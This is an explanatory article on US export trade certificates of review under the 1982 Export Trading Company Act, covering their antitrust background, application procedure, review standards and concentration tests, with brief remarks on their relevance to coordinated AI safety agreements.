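# Export Trade Certificates of Review: Antitrust Pre-Clearance under the 1982 Export Trading Company Act and Its Use as a Model for AI Safety Agreements

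## Antitrust risk for exporters and the 1982 Act

An export trade certificate of review, issued by the US Department of Commerce, shields named firms from most antitrust suits over the joint export activities it lists. Commerce can issue one only if the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, agrees. The certificates were created by Title III of the *Export Trading Company Act of 1982*, a law intended to get more American firms selling abroad, jointly if necessary. They are a form of pre-clearance, in which the government decides whether conduct is legal before it takes place. Under American antitrust law, firms usually act first, somebody sues, and a court decides years later whether the firms broke the law. Few exporters have used the certificates, and in 2024 there were only 69 holders.

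### What joint exporters had to fear

The central rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, whether among the states or "with foreign nations". A violation is a felony. Today a corporation risks a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. In 1982 the maximums were a $1 million fine for a corporation and three years in prison for an individual.

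Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal regardless of their effects. The standard cases are agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and a fair price or a good motive is no defence. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. These cases take longer, cost more and require the plaintiff to prove much more.

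Suppose three American chemical makers that compete at home want to bid jointly for a Brazilian order that none of them could fill alone. They have to agree on one price and split the tonnage. This would look like price fixing and market division if the buyer were American and the firms were simply dividing the business among themselves. With a Brazilian buyer, the outcome depends on how far the Sherman Act reaches when customers are foreign, which courts had not settled before 1982.

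Several parties could bring an antitrust case against an exporter. The Justice Department can bring criminal and civil cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, can bring civil cases under its own statute, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and under their states' own antitrust laws. Customers and competitors can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins collects treble damages (three times the proven loss) and legal fees.

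Private suits were especially important because officials could not stop them. In 1977 the Justice Department announced that it would not normally challenge a joint venture whose only effect was to reduce competition among its members in foreign markets. But Golden and Kolb's article *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1983) lists four cases in which federal courts applied the Sherman Act even though the main harm fell on a foreign party outside the United States. An exporter could therefore lose a private suit for treble damages even if the Justice Department had no objection to its venture.

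It is less clear how large the risk was. Garvey (1983), in *Exports, Banking and Antitrust*, thought that most of the relevant decisions already excluded purely foreign effects from antitrust law, and he wrote of a "perception" that the law stood in exporters' way. He was not a neutral observer, since he had been counsel to the House subcommittee that was most sceptical of new exemptions. But the four contrary cases do not refute him, because they show that the risk existed but give little evidence of how often it materialised.

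### The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918

Congress had tried to deal with this once before. In June 1917 Representative Webb read to the House a summary of a report in which the FTC complained that businessmen in Germany, England, Japan and other countries were "much freer to cooperate and combine" than Americans. The Webb-Pomerene Act followed a year later. It exempts from the Sherman Act any association that firms form solely to export, provided that the association does nothing else. Members can fix their export prices and divide foreign markets among themselves.

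An association loses the exemption if it restrains trade within the United States, restrains the exports of an American competitor, artificially or intentionally raises or lowers American prices, or substantially lessens domestic competition. The Act also covers only goods, so an engineering consultancy or an insurer cannot use the exemption for its services.

An association has to register with the FTC. It files a sworn statement with its places of business, the names and addresses of its officers and members, and its bylaws or certificate of incorporation, and the Commission can ask for more. The Commission does not then rule on whether the association's plans are lawful. In *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige* (1987), the Third Circuit Court of Appeals named this as the defect that Title III was meant to cure. Registration gave no immunity from public or private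 suits, and members "remained at risk" of a later finding that their activities had never been exempt, in which case they faced the ordinary penalties for conduct they had believed was legal.

Two mid-century judgments show how courts applied the Webb-Pomerene Act's antitrust exemption for exporters. In *United States v. United States Alkali Export Association* (1949), the association had agreed with foreign producers to divide world markets, assign quotas and fix prices. The court rejected its argument that the Act protected these agreements. A year later, *United States v. Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing Co.* concerned an export company through which manufacturers with four-fifths of American exports of coated abrasives sold their goods. The court held that members could make the company their only foreign outlet and that the company could set quotas and fix prices, but that the exemption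 did not cover the firms' joint factories abroad.

Golden and Kolb find the two rulings hard to reconcile and think the confusion discouraged firms. One way to reconcile them is that the alkali producers had made agreements with foreign rivals, while the approved part of the abrasives scheme was joint selling by American firms. But that distinction would have been harder for an association's lawyer to draw in 1940, before either ruling.

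The abrasives court also suggested that every successful export company may bring its members so close together that they compete less hard in the domestic market. Antitrust lawyers use the term "domestic spillover" for harm to competition inside the United States that results from cooperation on exports, and no drafting could remove this problem. The court held that inevitable effects of this kind do not make an association unlawful, but exporters may not learn which effects count as inevitable until trial.

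The Webb-Pomerene Act did poorly as export policy. Firms created 162 associations between 1918 and 1955, and in the early 1930s these handled about 19 percent of American exports. By 1976 the share had fallen to 1.5 percent, according to Golden and Kolb. In 1979 the National Commission for the Review of Antitrust Laws and Procedures, which reported to the President and the Attorney General, recommended repeal. According to the Third Circuit, it did so because the Act had never materially promoted exports in more than sixty years. The Commission found that the surviving associations shared the "pursuit of traditional cartel activities" rather than any gain in efficiency.

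The FTC had concluded that the exemption mostly served cartels. The sponsors of the new legislation in Congress looked at the same record and concluded that the exemption was too uncertain for honest exporters to rely on. These conclusions can both be true, because large producers of a uniform commodity, whom the FTC had found to be the exemption's main users, have the most to gain from fixing prices and may accept legal risk that would deter a small manufacturer.

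### How the 1982 Act came about

The growing trade deficit created political pressure for the Act, and demands for quotas and tariffs grew with it. Abbott (1982), a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Missing the Boat on Export Trading Companies* that many observers considered export promotion less harmful than import restrictions, because restrictions would invite retaliation.

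The Act's model was foreign trading companies, above all Japan's *sogo shosha*, which could find a buyer for a manufacturer, finance the sale, ship the goods and insure them. American export firms were smaller and typically did one or two of these jobs. Congress found that tens of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses made exportable goods or services but did not export them, and it wanted American intermediaries large enough to export on their behalf. The *Export Trading Company Act Guidelines* of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, list two obstacles the Act was meant to remove: restrictions on bank investment and export financing, and uncertainty about how antitrust law applied to exports.

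None of the eleven findings at the head of the statute mentions antitrust. The closest Garvey could find was a remark that "business attitudes" and "Government regulations" had hampered trading companies. He also doubted the rest of the diagnosis. About 2,000 export trading firms were already operating in the United States, and the Japanese trading houses themselves sold American goods abroad. Mitsui's American arm exported $3.8 billion worth in 1980. The Reagan administration nevertheless expected at least $11 billion in extra sales and more than 300,000 new jobs within five years. The consultancy Chase Econometrics forecast as many as 640,000 jobs, but it assumed a constant exchange rate. Garvey objected that higher exports would strengthen the dollar, which would reduce other exporters' sales.

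Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced the first bill in 1978. The Senate passed a version by 77 votes to 0 in September 1980, but it died in the House, partly because members of the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee thought it raised serious questions that they had too little time left in the session to examine. The Senate passed its next bill by 93 to 0 in April 1981. By then Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had proposed that if the Sherman Act hindered harmless exporting, Congress should narrow the Act rather than create new exemptions and officials to administer them.

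The exemption also faced opposition on principle. James Rahl, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Rodino's subcommittee that it would encourage American firms to form cartels and to join foreign ones. He warned that past experience pointed to a serious risk that firms that had agreed to divide up foreign markets would secretly include the American market in their agreement.

In July 1982 the House passed its own version, which gave the antitrust decision to a different department than the Senate's did, though Golden and Kolb call the two bills substantially the same. Under the House bill, an export association would ask the Attorney General for a binding advisory opinion on its plans, and a favourable opinion would protect it from liability. Under the Senate bill, the Commerce Department would certify the plans. The choice mattered because Commerce promotes exports, while the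 Justice Department prosecutes cartels, and some commentators had accused Justice officials of outright hostility to the Webb-Pomerene Act. An exporter would presumably have preferred to apply to Commerce, and anyone who shared Rahl's fears would have wanted Justice to decide.

The compromise gave each side part of what it wanted. The Secretary of Commerce receives applications but can issue a certificate only if the Attorney General concurs. Both chambers agreed to this on October 1, 1982, and President Reagan signed the Act a week later. The Act also included an amended version of Rodino's proposal, so exporters got both a narrower Sherman Act and a certificate. The Webb-Pomerene Act remained in force and still offers exporters an exemption without advance approval.

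The Act has four titles. Title I contains the findings and sets up an office in the Commerce Department to promote export trading companies. Title II lets bank holding companies invest up to 5 percent of their capital and surplus in such companies. Title III creates the certificate of review, which any exporter can apply for, whether or not it is a trading company. Title IV, the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA), excludes export conduct from the Sherman Act unless it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce, including the business of other American exporters.

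AI developers now face a similar problem with agreements on safety. In September 2026, paying subscribers sued four leading companies over an alleged pact to slow their work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The certificate of review is narrower and has been in use for four decades. Officials examine one described arrangement in advance, attach conditions, and give the participants protection that also applies in private lawsuits.

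## How an application is filed, reviewed and decided

The three chemical makers that want to bid jointly in Brazil could apply for a certificate before they agree on a price. They would describe the bid to the Commerce Department, submit their domestic and foreign sales figures, and wait three months or more while Commerce and the Justice Department reviewed the plan. Sections 302 to 305 and 309 of the Act set out the procedure, along with regulations that Commerce adopted in January 1985, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Export Trade Certificates of Review* (2021).

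### Who may apply, and for what

Any "person" may apply. Congress defined the word to cover US residents, partnerships and corporations formed under American law, state and local government bodies, and associations of any of these. A single company can apply, even if exports are a small part of its business.

The applicant that receives a certificate is called its holder. Other firms share the protection only if the certificate names them as members. A foreign company cannot apply because it is not a "person" under the Act, but its American subsidiary can. The foreign company can also become a member of someone else's certificate.

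The conduct has to be export trade, which the Act defines as trade or commerce in goods or services "exported, or in the course of being exported" from the United States to a foreign country. The International Trade Administration's guidelines interpret this definition fairly broadly. The goods can be foreign-made, as long as someone imports them and then sells them abroad. A sale between two American firms may count if the product is on its way abroad. Licences of patents and know-how for use abroad count as exported services, and fish that American vessels catch in American waters and sell at sea count as exported goods.

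Making goods in the United States ordinarily does not count, even if every unit is meant for a foreign buyer. The guidelines contain no argument for this rule, but it fits the wording of the Act, since goods still on the production line are hardly "in the course of being exported". There is probably also a practical reason. Competitors that ran a plant together, or agreed on how much each would produce, would be coordinating while the output could still go to American customers. So the chemical makers could seek a certificate for their joint price and their split of the Brazilian tonnage, but not for a joint factory, which they could still build subject to ordinary antitrust law.

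The guidelines allow some activities close to production. Minor changes to a product or its packaging to suit a foreign market can qualify, as can research and design done exclusively for export. Overseas investment generally falls outside the scheme, though a warehouse that stores exported goods until the buyer collects them is normally eligible.

### Preparing the application

Commerce charges no fee. Its trade specialists advise applicants and help them prepare the application for free, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*. An applicant that thinks a question is irrelevant to its case can ask before filing to have it waived.

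The standard form, the International Trade Administration's *ETCA Application* (2021), begins with information about the firms. The applicant lists every member and whoever controls each one, and supplies charters, bylaws and annual reports. It also names its own directors and managers and discloses their ties to the members or to other companies in the same line of business.

The applicant then gives domestic and export sales for itself and each member for the previous two fiscal years. For each product, it estimates total sales in the United States by all companies, the number of domestic producers and importers, and the participating firms' combined share of the American market. It names the five largest competitors outside the group, with their shares, and describes the suppliers of similar products. An applicant seeking to cover "all products" may skip the estimate of total American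 sales.

Most of these questions concern the American market, even though the programme is for exports. The officials are looking for domestic spillover, so they need to know how much of the home market the cooperating firms control.

Commerce can certify only the conduct that the application describes. The regulations require applicants to state what antitrust concern, if any, each item of conduct raises. Applicants must also disclose any exchange of information among competing suppliers about domestic prices, production or sales, even if they don't want protection for it, and say whether they expect the exported goods to return to the United States.

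Collecting the figures carries some risk, because competitors that show each other their recent sales to complete the form are exchanging sensitive information before they have a certificate. Commerce suggests on the form that an unrelated third party, such as a lawyer or consultant, could compile and submit the data. The applicant signs a statement that every member has authorised the application and that the contents are, to the best of its belief, true and complete. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the start.

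### The 90-day clock

Commerce has five working days after receipt to decide whether the application is complete. If it does not act in that time, the application counts as submitted on the sixth day. The later deadlines run from the date of submission.

An April 2025 application by the Association for the Administration of Rice Quotas shows the sequence. The association holds a certificate for exporting American rice under tariff-rate quotas, which are quantities that a country admits at a low or zero tariff and that exporters must divide among themselves. It applied to amend the certificate, partly to reflect Britain's departure from the European Union. Amendments go through the same procedure as new applications. *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2025), the International Trade Administration's notice of the application, gives the submission and publication dates below, and a later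 notice from the agency gives the decision date. The dates marked "due" follow from the regulations.

| Step | Time limit | Rice application, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Application counts as submitted | Normally within five working days of receipt | April 10 |
| Commerce sends the application to Justice | 7 days after submission | Due April 17 |
| Commerce sends a notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal | 10 days after submission | Notice dated April 21 |
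| Notice appears | None in the regulations | May 2 |
| Public comments close | 20 days after publication | Due May 22 |
| Commerce sends Justice a proposed certificate | 30 days before the decision is due | Due June 9 |
| Justice states any objection | 10 days before the decision is due | Due June 30 |
| Commerce decides | 90 days after submission | July 9 |

The tenth day after submission was a Sunday, so the deadline for the notice moved to Monday, April 21. Commerce issued the amended certificate on the ninetieth day, the last day allowed.

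The regulations give Commerce more time than the Act does. The Act requires Commerce to "publish" its notice within ten days of receiving an application. The regulations only require it to deliver the notice to the Federal Register within ten days of submission, and the rice notice appeared after 22 days. The Act also starts the 90-day period at receipt and has no provision for suspending it. The regulations start the period at submission, allow an extra 30 days if the applicant agrees, and suspend it whenever Commerce or Justice needs more information.

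A suspension begins on the day Commerce sends a written request and lasts until it has a complete answer. If Justice wanted the information, it must also agree that the answer is complete. An applicant may refuse to answer, in which case the two departments consider whether they already know enough. If either decides they do not, Commerce must ask again or deny the application. The regulations don't limit the number of requests or the length of a suspension, so the 90 days limit the government's working time, and the applicant may wait much longer.

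Northwest Fruit Exporters, an association of apple, pear and cherry firms, has waited longer than the extended limit of 120 days at least twice. The International Trade Administration counted one of its amendments as submitted on August 19, 2024 and issued it 142 days later, on January 8, 2025. The next took 165 days, from July 25, 2025 to January 6, 2026, according to PRIA's *Northwest Exporters Now Certified for Cherry Shipments Too*, a summary on a website that tracks federal notices. Requests for information or missed deadlines could explain the delays, but the dates alone don't show which. Neither the Act nor the regulations grant a certificate by default if Commerce is late.

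An exporter facing a bidding deadline can ask for faster treatment. Commerce has ten days after submission to answer the request and needs the Attorney General's agreement to grant it. If it grants the request, it must decide the application within 45 days, according to *Expediting the certification process* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations, as of June 4, 2026. Commerce may not issue any certificate, expedited or otherwise, until 30 days after it publishes the notice, so the 30-day figure sometimes given for expedited review is a minimum.

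The minimum limits how much time expedited review can save. If a notice took as long to appear as the one for the rice association, Commerce could not issue an expedited certificate before day 52. That is about five weeks sooner than the ordinary 90 days, which may not be soon enough for an exporter bidding on a foreign tender.

### How Justice concurs

Commerce runs the procedure and Justice has a veto. Commerce receives the application, deals with the applicant, publishes the notices and drafts the certificate. Within the first week, it sends Justice's Antitrust Division a copy of the application and any relevant information it already holds. It also passes on the public comments.

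Both departments decide whether the conduct meets the four standards in section 303(a), which mostly concern harm to competition in the United States and to other American exporters. The applicant must show that it does. If the applicant succeeds, Commerce must issue the certificate, even if it thinks the venture unwise. The two departments may also approve part of a plan or attach conditions. If the applicant supplied a draft certificate, Commerce must consult the applicant before issuing a different one.

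If Justice refuses to concur in the proposed certificate, it must give reasons, and Commerce can either revise the certificate until Justice concurs or deny the application. If Justice receives the proposed certificate on time but does not respond by its deadline, its silence counts as concurrence under the regulations.

This rule appears in the 2021 edition of the regulations and in the copy that Commerce posts under the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act*. In June 2026, the government's online edition, which is not an official legal text, still included the matching rule for expedited applications. That July, the eCFR's *Title 15* listed the whole set of regulations as in force. There is no sign that Commerce has withdrawn the rule for ordinary applications.

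The Act requires the Attorney General's concurrence and makes no exception for silence. Justice did accept the rule, since the Attorney General also has to concur in the regulations. Still, a competitor challenging a certificate issued after silence could argue that nobody at Justice had judged the plan. Under the regulations, the court's record includes the Attorney General's response "indicating concurrence or nonconcurrence", and after silence there would be no response to include.

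In practice the rule probably guards against neglect more than resistance. Justice has had the application for about two months by the time the proposed certificate arrives, and an official who wants more time can easily stop the clock by having Commerce ask the applicant for more information.

### Denial and reconsideration

When Commerce denies all or part of an application, it must give the applicant its reasons in writing. The applicant then has 30 days to ask for reconsideration and can request an informal meeting with both departments. Commerce must answer within another 30 days. It can change its decision only if the Attorney General concurs, and the regulations have no rule at this stage that treats the Attorney General's silence as concurrence. The applicant can also challenge the decision in federal district court.

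A denial does not prohibit the conduct. The firms can still go ahead without a certificate, subject to ordinary antitrust law, as they could have done without applying. But officials will have found in writing that the plan failed a test of harm to competition, and a customer suing for treble damages would want to show that finding to a jury.

Under Section 305(c), neither a denial nor the reasons for it can be used as evidence for an antitrust claim in any court or agency proceeding. The same rule covers a decision to revoke or amend a certificate. Without it, a lawyer might well advise a client with a doubtful plan not to apply, even though advance review is most useful for doubtful plans.

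The rule gives the applicant limited protection. It keeps the government's decision and reasons out of evidence, but a plaintiff can still try to prove the underlying facts in other ways. Commerce also publishes a notice of every denial, so potential plaintiffs can learn of it, and by then the Antitrust Division knows the applicant's plan. A rejected applicant can demand its documents back, and the departments must then return all copies within 30 days, except for material already made public.

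An applicant that expects a denial can withdraw at any time before the decision, get its documents back and file again later. Withdrawal spares the firm a published denial, although the notice of its application will usually have appeared by then.

### What stays confidential and what Commerce publishes

Everything anyone submits in connection with a certificate is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Officials also may not disclose confidential commercial or financial information if its release would harm the firm that supplied it. The firm must mark the material it considers confidential.

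Confidentiality has exceptions. Congress and its committees can obtain the information on request, and a court or agency can obtain it under a protective order in a proceeding. Officials may also disclose it if the firm consents or another federal statute requires it. They may disclose confidential information if deciding on a certificate requires it, but only if a non-confidential summary would be inadequate and the firm has had a chance to explain the harm disclosure would cause. The Act lets Commerce adopt a rule for sharing information with other federal agencies and the states on similar terms, but the regulations contain no such rule.

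These protections also cover people who comment on an application. A competitor or customer can submit confidential evidence against a plan along with a version that omits the confidential material, and Commerce will show the applicant that version if necessary for the decision. This makes objecting safer for a small supplier that depends on the applicant, though the applicant may have to answer an objection without seeing all the evidence.

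The arrangement's existence is public from the start, because the Federal Register notice identifies the applicant and each member and summarises the conduct. The rice notice, for example, lists 28 members or groups of affiliated members, including American subsidiaries of Japanese and Spanish companies, and describes the proposed changes to how they share the quotas. It contains no sales figures or market shares. Commerce later publishes a summary of any certificate it issues, and anyone can inspect and copy the full text.

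Applicants can influence how much the notice reveals, because the regulations invite them to propose a non-confidential summary for it. According to the guidelines, officials and applicants have managed to write the public documents without disclosing confidential information. However, a firm that uses the procedure cannot keep its participation secret.

### Keeping, changing and losing a certificate

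The Act sets no expiry date, so a certificate lasts until the government revokes it or the holder gives it up. The holder must promptly report any change that affects what the certificate covers. It must also file an annual report within 45 days of each anniversary, updating the information in the original application. Commerce sends a copy to Justice and can revoke or modify the certificate if the report is missing or incomplete.

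A firm that joins the group later has no protection until an amendment names it. The California Almond Export Association applied in 2025 to add one company, Treehouse California Almonds (PRIA, *California Almond Group Updates Export Trade Certificate for Smoother Overseas Deals*). Members' product listings also need to be kept current. In the Northwest Fruit Exporters amendment of January 2025, five companies left the certificate, one member added cherries and changed the capitalisation of its name, another dropped cherries, and a third dropped pears. The amended certificate has 71 members, each with its own products and corporate changes to track.

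Commerce treats an amendment like a new application, so even small changes go through public notice and review by Justice. The delay matters less because an approved amendment takes effect from the date of submission. The fruit exporters' changes of January 2025, for example, applied from the previous August. A new member could start cooperating as soon as the application counted as submitted, but if Commerce rejected the amendment, the firm would have had no protection for those months. Approval would not protect a first-time applicant's earlier conduct, because a new certificate protects only conduct that takes place while it is in effect.

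If Commerce or Justice has reason to think the conduct no longer meets the four standards, Commerce must ask the certificate holder for information, and refusing to provide it is a ground for revocation. Justice can also use civil investigative demands, which compel people to produce documents or testimony before any lawsuit begins. It cannot send one to a certificate holder that is the target of the investigation, but it can send them to others, including the holder's customers and competitors.

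If the concern remains, Commerce sends a letter setting out the facts that may justify revoking or modifying the certificate. The holder has 30 days to answer, which Commerce can extend by another 30 for good cause. A holder that does not answer is taken to have admitted the allegations in the letter, whereas Justice's silence during the application counts in the applicant's favour. When facts are in dispute, the holder can ask for an informal meeting. Commerce then proposes findings of fact, which do not bind the Attorney General.

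Commerce can issue a certificate only if Justice agrees, and either department can later cause it to be revoked or narrowed. If the Attorney General alone concludes that the conduct no longer meets the standards, Commerce must revoke or narrow the certificate. Justice can therefore act on doubts that it did not raise, or did not have, when the certificate was issued. A holder planning a long-term venture depends on the continuing approval of both departments, whose leadership changes with each administration.

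Revocation or modification of a certificate takes effect between 30 and 90 days after Commerce notifies the holder of its decision. Commerce publishes the outcome, even if it decides to leave the certificate unchanged. A holder can surrender its certificate at any time, without anyone's consent, by giving Commerce written notice. The certificate ends on the day Commerce receives the notice.

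## The four standards a certificate must meet

Once the three chemical makers have filed for their Brazilian bid, Commerce and Justice have to decide whether the plan meets four standards, which Congress set in section 303(a) of the Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce*, the applicant must establish that its conduct will:

1. neither substantially lessen competition or restrain trade within the United States, nor substantially restrain a competitor's exports;
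2. not unreasonably raise, stabilise or depress American prices for the class of goods or services it exports;
3. not amount to unfair methods of competition against other exporters of that class of goods or services;
4. not include any act that one could reasonably expect to lead to the sale of the exported goods or services in the United States, for consumption or resale.

All four standards require a prediction. Katz (1986), the trial judge in the first lawsuit over a certificate, wrote in *Horizons International, Inc. v. Baldridge* that the House Judiciary Committee wanted officials to predict whether conduct was likely to violate antitrust law. The Third Circuit later reversed the decision on other points. Katz also quotes the conference report on the final bill, which said the standards "encompass the full range of the antitrust laws". On that view, a certificate is closer to a ruling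 that a plan is legal than to permission to break the law.

### Where the standards came from and what they rule out

Little in the four standards was new. The Third Circuit traced the first two to section 2 of the Webb-Pomerene Act, the 1918 exemption for export associations. The Senate report on the 1982 bill described the standards as largely codifying how courts had interpreted that exemption.

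Congress changed some of the 1918 Act's wording. The 1918 Act prohibits any restraint on the exports of a "domestic competitor", while the 1982 Act covers any competitor but prohibits only a substantial restraint. The 1918 Act also forbids acts that "artificially or intentionally" raise or lower American prices, and the 1982 Act replaces these words with "unreasonably". The new wording is probably easier on exporters. Under the old wording, a plaintiff could accuse a firm of intentionally raising American prices if the firm knew that a large foreign order would leave less for customers at home, even if it only wanted to fill the order.

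According to the International Trade Administration's guidelines, the most common issue is harm to competition within the United States, which the agencies assess with a separate two-step test. The rule on competitors' exports covers predatory conduct and denying a rival the use of an essential facility, such as the only terminal that can load a product onto ships. The guidelines treat such cases as rare. Taking customers from other American exporters does not disqualify a group from getting a certificate, nor does accounting for a large share of American supply. On this point the guidelines cite the 1950 judgment on coated abrasives.

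The standard on prices depends on why prices rise. If Asian buyers want more almonds and growers export more of the crop, almonds may become more expensive in the United States. The agencies regard that as a legitimate response to foreign demand. But they would deny the certificate if the same growers agreed to export part of the crop in order to raise the domestic price of the rest. The price increase could be identical in both cases, so officials have to judge the growers' purpose. Katz saw a weakness in this approach, since officials rely heavily on what applicants tell them, and a group that intends to abuse its certificate is unlikely to reveal its motives.

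Congress took the ban on unfair methods of competition from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act. The ban adds little in practice, because the agencies apply it to anti-competitive conduct that would substantially restrict other American exporters, which the first standard already excludes. According to the Third Circuit, Congress included it because a certificate would block suits under the FTC Act. Section 4 of the Webb-Pomerene Act had extended the FTC Act's ban to unfair methods used in export trade, even when the conduct took place abroad.

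The resale standard covers exported goods that return to the United States. The Webb-Pomerene Act has no exact counterpart, although it implicitly excluded such goods because it covered only export trade. The Third Circuit found similar language in section 2(a) of the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against price discrimination.

Read literally, this standard would exclude any plan under which some of the goods would predictably return to the United States. The agencies read it more loosely and, if the applicant expects goods to return, ask whether sales of those goods could substantially affect the American market. Goods that foreign firms substantially transform or build into something else don't count, so American wood chips that came back as paper wouldn't prevent certification. A court could take the stricter view, but the Third Circuit described an early version of the agencies' reading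 without objecting to it.

An example in the guidelines shows how much a plan can restrict trade and still meet the standards. An American radio maker with 5 percent of the home market licenses a transistor patent to a German manufacturer. The license requires the German firm to buy certain components from the American company and forbids it to export radios containing the transistor to the United States.

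The export ban keeps the German firm's radios with the licensed transistor away from American shoppers, but the American firm could block those radios anyway because it also holds a US patent on the transistor. The German firm can still sell radios with other transistors in the United States. Even if it used the licensed transistor in everything it made, and so in effect left the American market, the loss would be small, because the market in the example has 20 radio makers and none has more than 10 percent. The component requirement is also acceptable, since the licensee could use other transistors that do the same job. According to the guidelines, the licence would probably qualify.

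### Benefits that do not count

All four standards concern competition and its effects on prices and trade. None lets officials weigh other public benefits, such as jobs, national security or safety, against harm to competition. Officials cannot count export growth in a plan's favor either. A plan that would double the applicants' foreign sales fails if it would substantially lessen competition at home, and applicants do not have to show that their exports will grow. If AI developers agreed to reduce a danger, officials likewise could not weigh that benefit against harm to competition.

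This also means Commerce cannot refuse a plan for other reasons, such as that the product pollutes or that the country needs the goods at home.

Higher prices for foreign customers don't count against a plan, because the standards cover prices and competition within the United States and the exports of other firms. If the chemical makers bid jointly, the Brazilian buyer may pay more than it would have if they had made three separate offers. Officials can still certify the joint price, although agreeing on a price for an American customer could send the firms' managers to prison.

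### The two-step test for agreements among competitors

Agreements between an exporter and its distributors or customers seldom fail the standards. An exporter can usually give one agent exclusive rights to a country, restrict where the agent resells, or require it to buy a second product along with the first. Under the guidelines, these terms should meet the standards unless they are likely to create market power in the United States or help firms coordinate prices or output there.

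Agreements among competitors get more scrutiny. The agencies first ask whether the joint conduct can affect American commerce, and if it cannot, they certify it. For instance, competitors may jointly set export prices and quantities for a product that is illegal to sell in the United States. They may also exchange information related only to exporting, such as the names of customers in a foreign market.

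If an effect is possible, the agencies ask whether the venture is likely to cause substantial domestic spillover. The guidelines describe two ways this can happen. Competitors may share prices or other sensitive information about their American sales while working together on exports, or they may manipulate domestic supply to move domestic prices.

The chemical makers' bid would have to pass this second step, because the three firms compete at home. To agree on a price and divide the tonnage, they would probably want to discuss costs and spare capacity. Knowing these details about each other would also help them avoid competing hard for American customers.

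The analysis then resembles a merger review. The agencies define the relevant market, meaning the product and the area within which firms compete to sell it, and look at how concentrated that market would be if the participants had merged. This assumption exaggerates the danger, since export partners, unlike merged firms, are supposed to keep competing at home. But if a venture looks harmless even on that assumption, officials can stop there, and the guidelines call this a "useful threshold test".

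### Measuring concentration

The guidelines refer to the Justice Department's merger guidelines, which in 1984 used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many very small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when two firms merge, even though their combined share stays the same.

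In the guidelines' example, a market has about 20 firms of equal size, and four of them form an export venture. Each firm has 5 percent and the four together have 20 percent. The guidelines leave out the arithmetic, which is short:

- Before the venture: 20 × 5² = 500
- With the four firms treated as one: 20² + 16 × 5² = 400 + 400 = 800
- Increase: 300

Even an increase of 300 points matters only if the market ends up above 1,000, according to Katz's summary of the 1984 merger guidelines. A market below that level counted as unconcentrated. If the market ended up between 1,000 and 1,800, the Justice Department was likely to challenge a merger that added more than 100 points. Above 1,800, an increase of more than 50 was enough.

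The example ends at 800, so the agencies would clear the venture without a detailed study. Even if the four stopped competing with each other completely and tried to keep American prices high, their customers could buy from the sixteen independent competitors that remained.

With ten equal firms, the outcome of the threshold test changes. The index starts at 10 × 10² = 1,000. Treating four of the firms as one gives 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200, an increase of 1,200. The agencies could still issue a certificate, as they did for a venture of four chemical producers in highly concentrated markets, but they would have to look beyond market shares. The guidelines list six further features:

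- how easily new firms can enter the market, since an inflated price attracts entrants;
- how easily the firms in the industry can expand supply, because those outside the venture could then fill the gap if its members held back;
- how similar the firms' products are, because it is simpler to coordinate one price for identical goods than many prices for different ones;
- whether there are large buyers, who can play suppliers off against each other;
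- whether the participants have coordinated American prices or output in the past;
- whether American demand is stable or variable, since firms find it harder to tell whether a partner is undercutting them when sales fluctuate anyway.

The reasons given here come from standard antitrust economics, since the guidelines only name the features. They do not rank the features or specify how many must support the same conclusion. Two groups of officials could therefore disagree about the same concentrated market, and an applicant in such a market cannot determine the outcome from its sales figures before it files.

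How often competitors work together also matters. Competitors that cooperate on a single contract, or meet only occasionally, have no continuing opportunity to coordinate at home. This would help the chemical makers, who want to bid for one order. A permanent joint sales office in the same industry would be harder to clear.

If the agencies still expect substantial harm, they can narrow the activities the certificate covers or add safeguards. The U.S. Code allows any condition that either the Secretary of Commerce or the Attorney General considers necessary to ensure the conduct meets the standards. The Justice Department can therefore insist on a condition that Commerce thinks unnecessary.

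The most common concern is the exchange of information. Certificates ordinarily bar the parties from intentionally exchanging competitively sensitive information unless the certificate allows it. Officials will permit an exchange if it belongs to the export business and is unlikely to substantially harm competition in the United States. The applicant can show that the information could not affect American competition, or that the exchange would be neutral or make the market more competitive. When officials know too little to judge the effect, they leave the exchange out of the certificate, so gaps in the evidence count against the applicant.

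### What certificates allow and forbid

According to an archived International Trade Administration description of the programme, officials may certify activities such as setting export prices jointly, dividing foreign markets or customers, refusing to deal, making exclusive agreements, exchanging business information and jointly licensing technology. Individual certificates combine these permissions with conditions suited to the industry.

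The International Trade Administration has published some older certificates as models, with the names removed. *Sample 9* covers an association of five wood chip companies, and *Sample 1* covers a company with eight members that handle California almonds. In October 2019, the National Pecan Shellers Association received a certificate, which the agency summarised in the Federal Register.

| | Wood chips | Almonds | Pecans |
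|---|---|---|---|
| Export prices | Members may agree on them | Members may set sale, minimum and target prices | An independent third party combines members' asking prices in a joint bid |
| Export quantities | Members may discuss demand abroad and the supply available for export | Each member decides how much to offer, and the group may agree on sales within those amounts | Each member decides how much to offer |
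| Foreign markets and customers | No permission to divide them | Members may divide them | Members may divide them |
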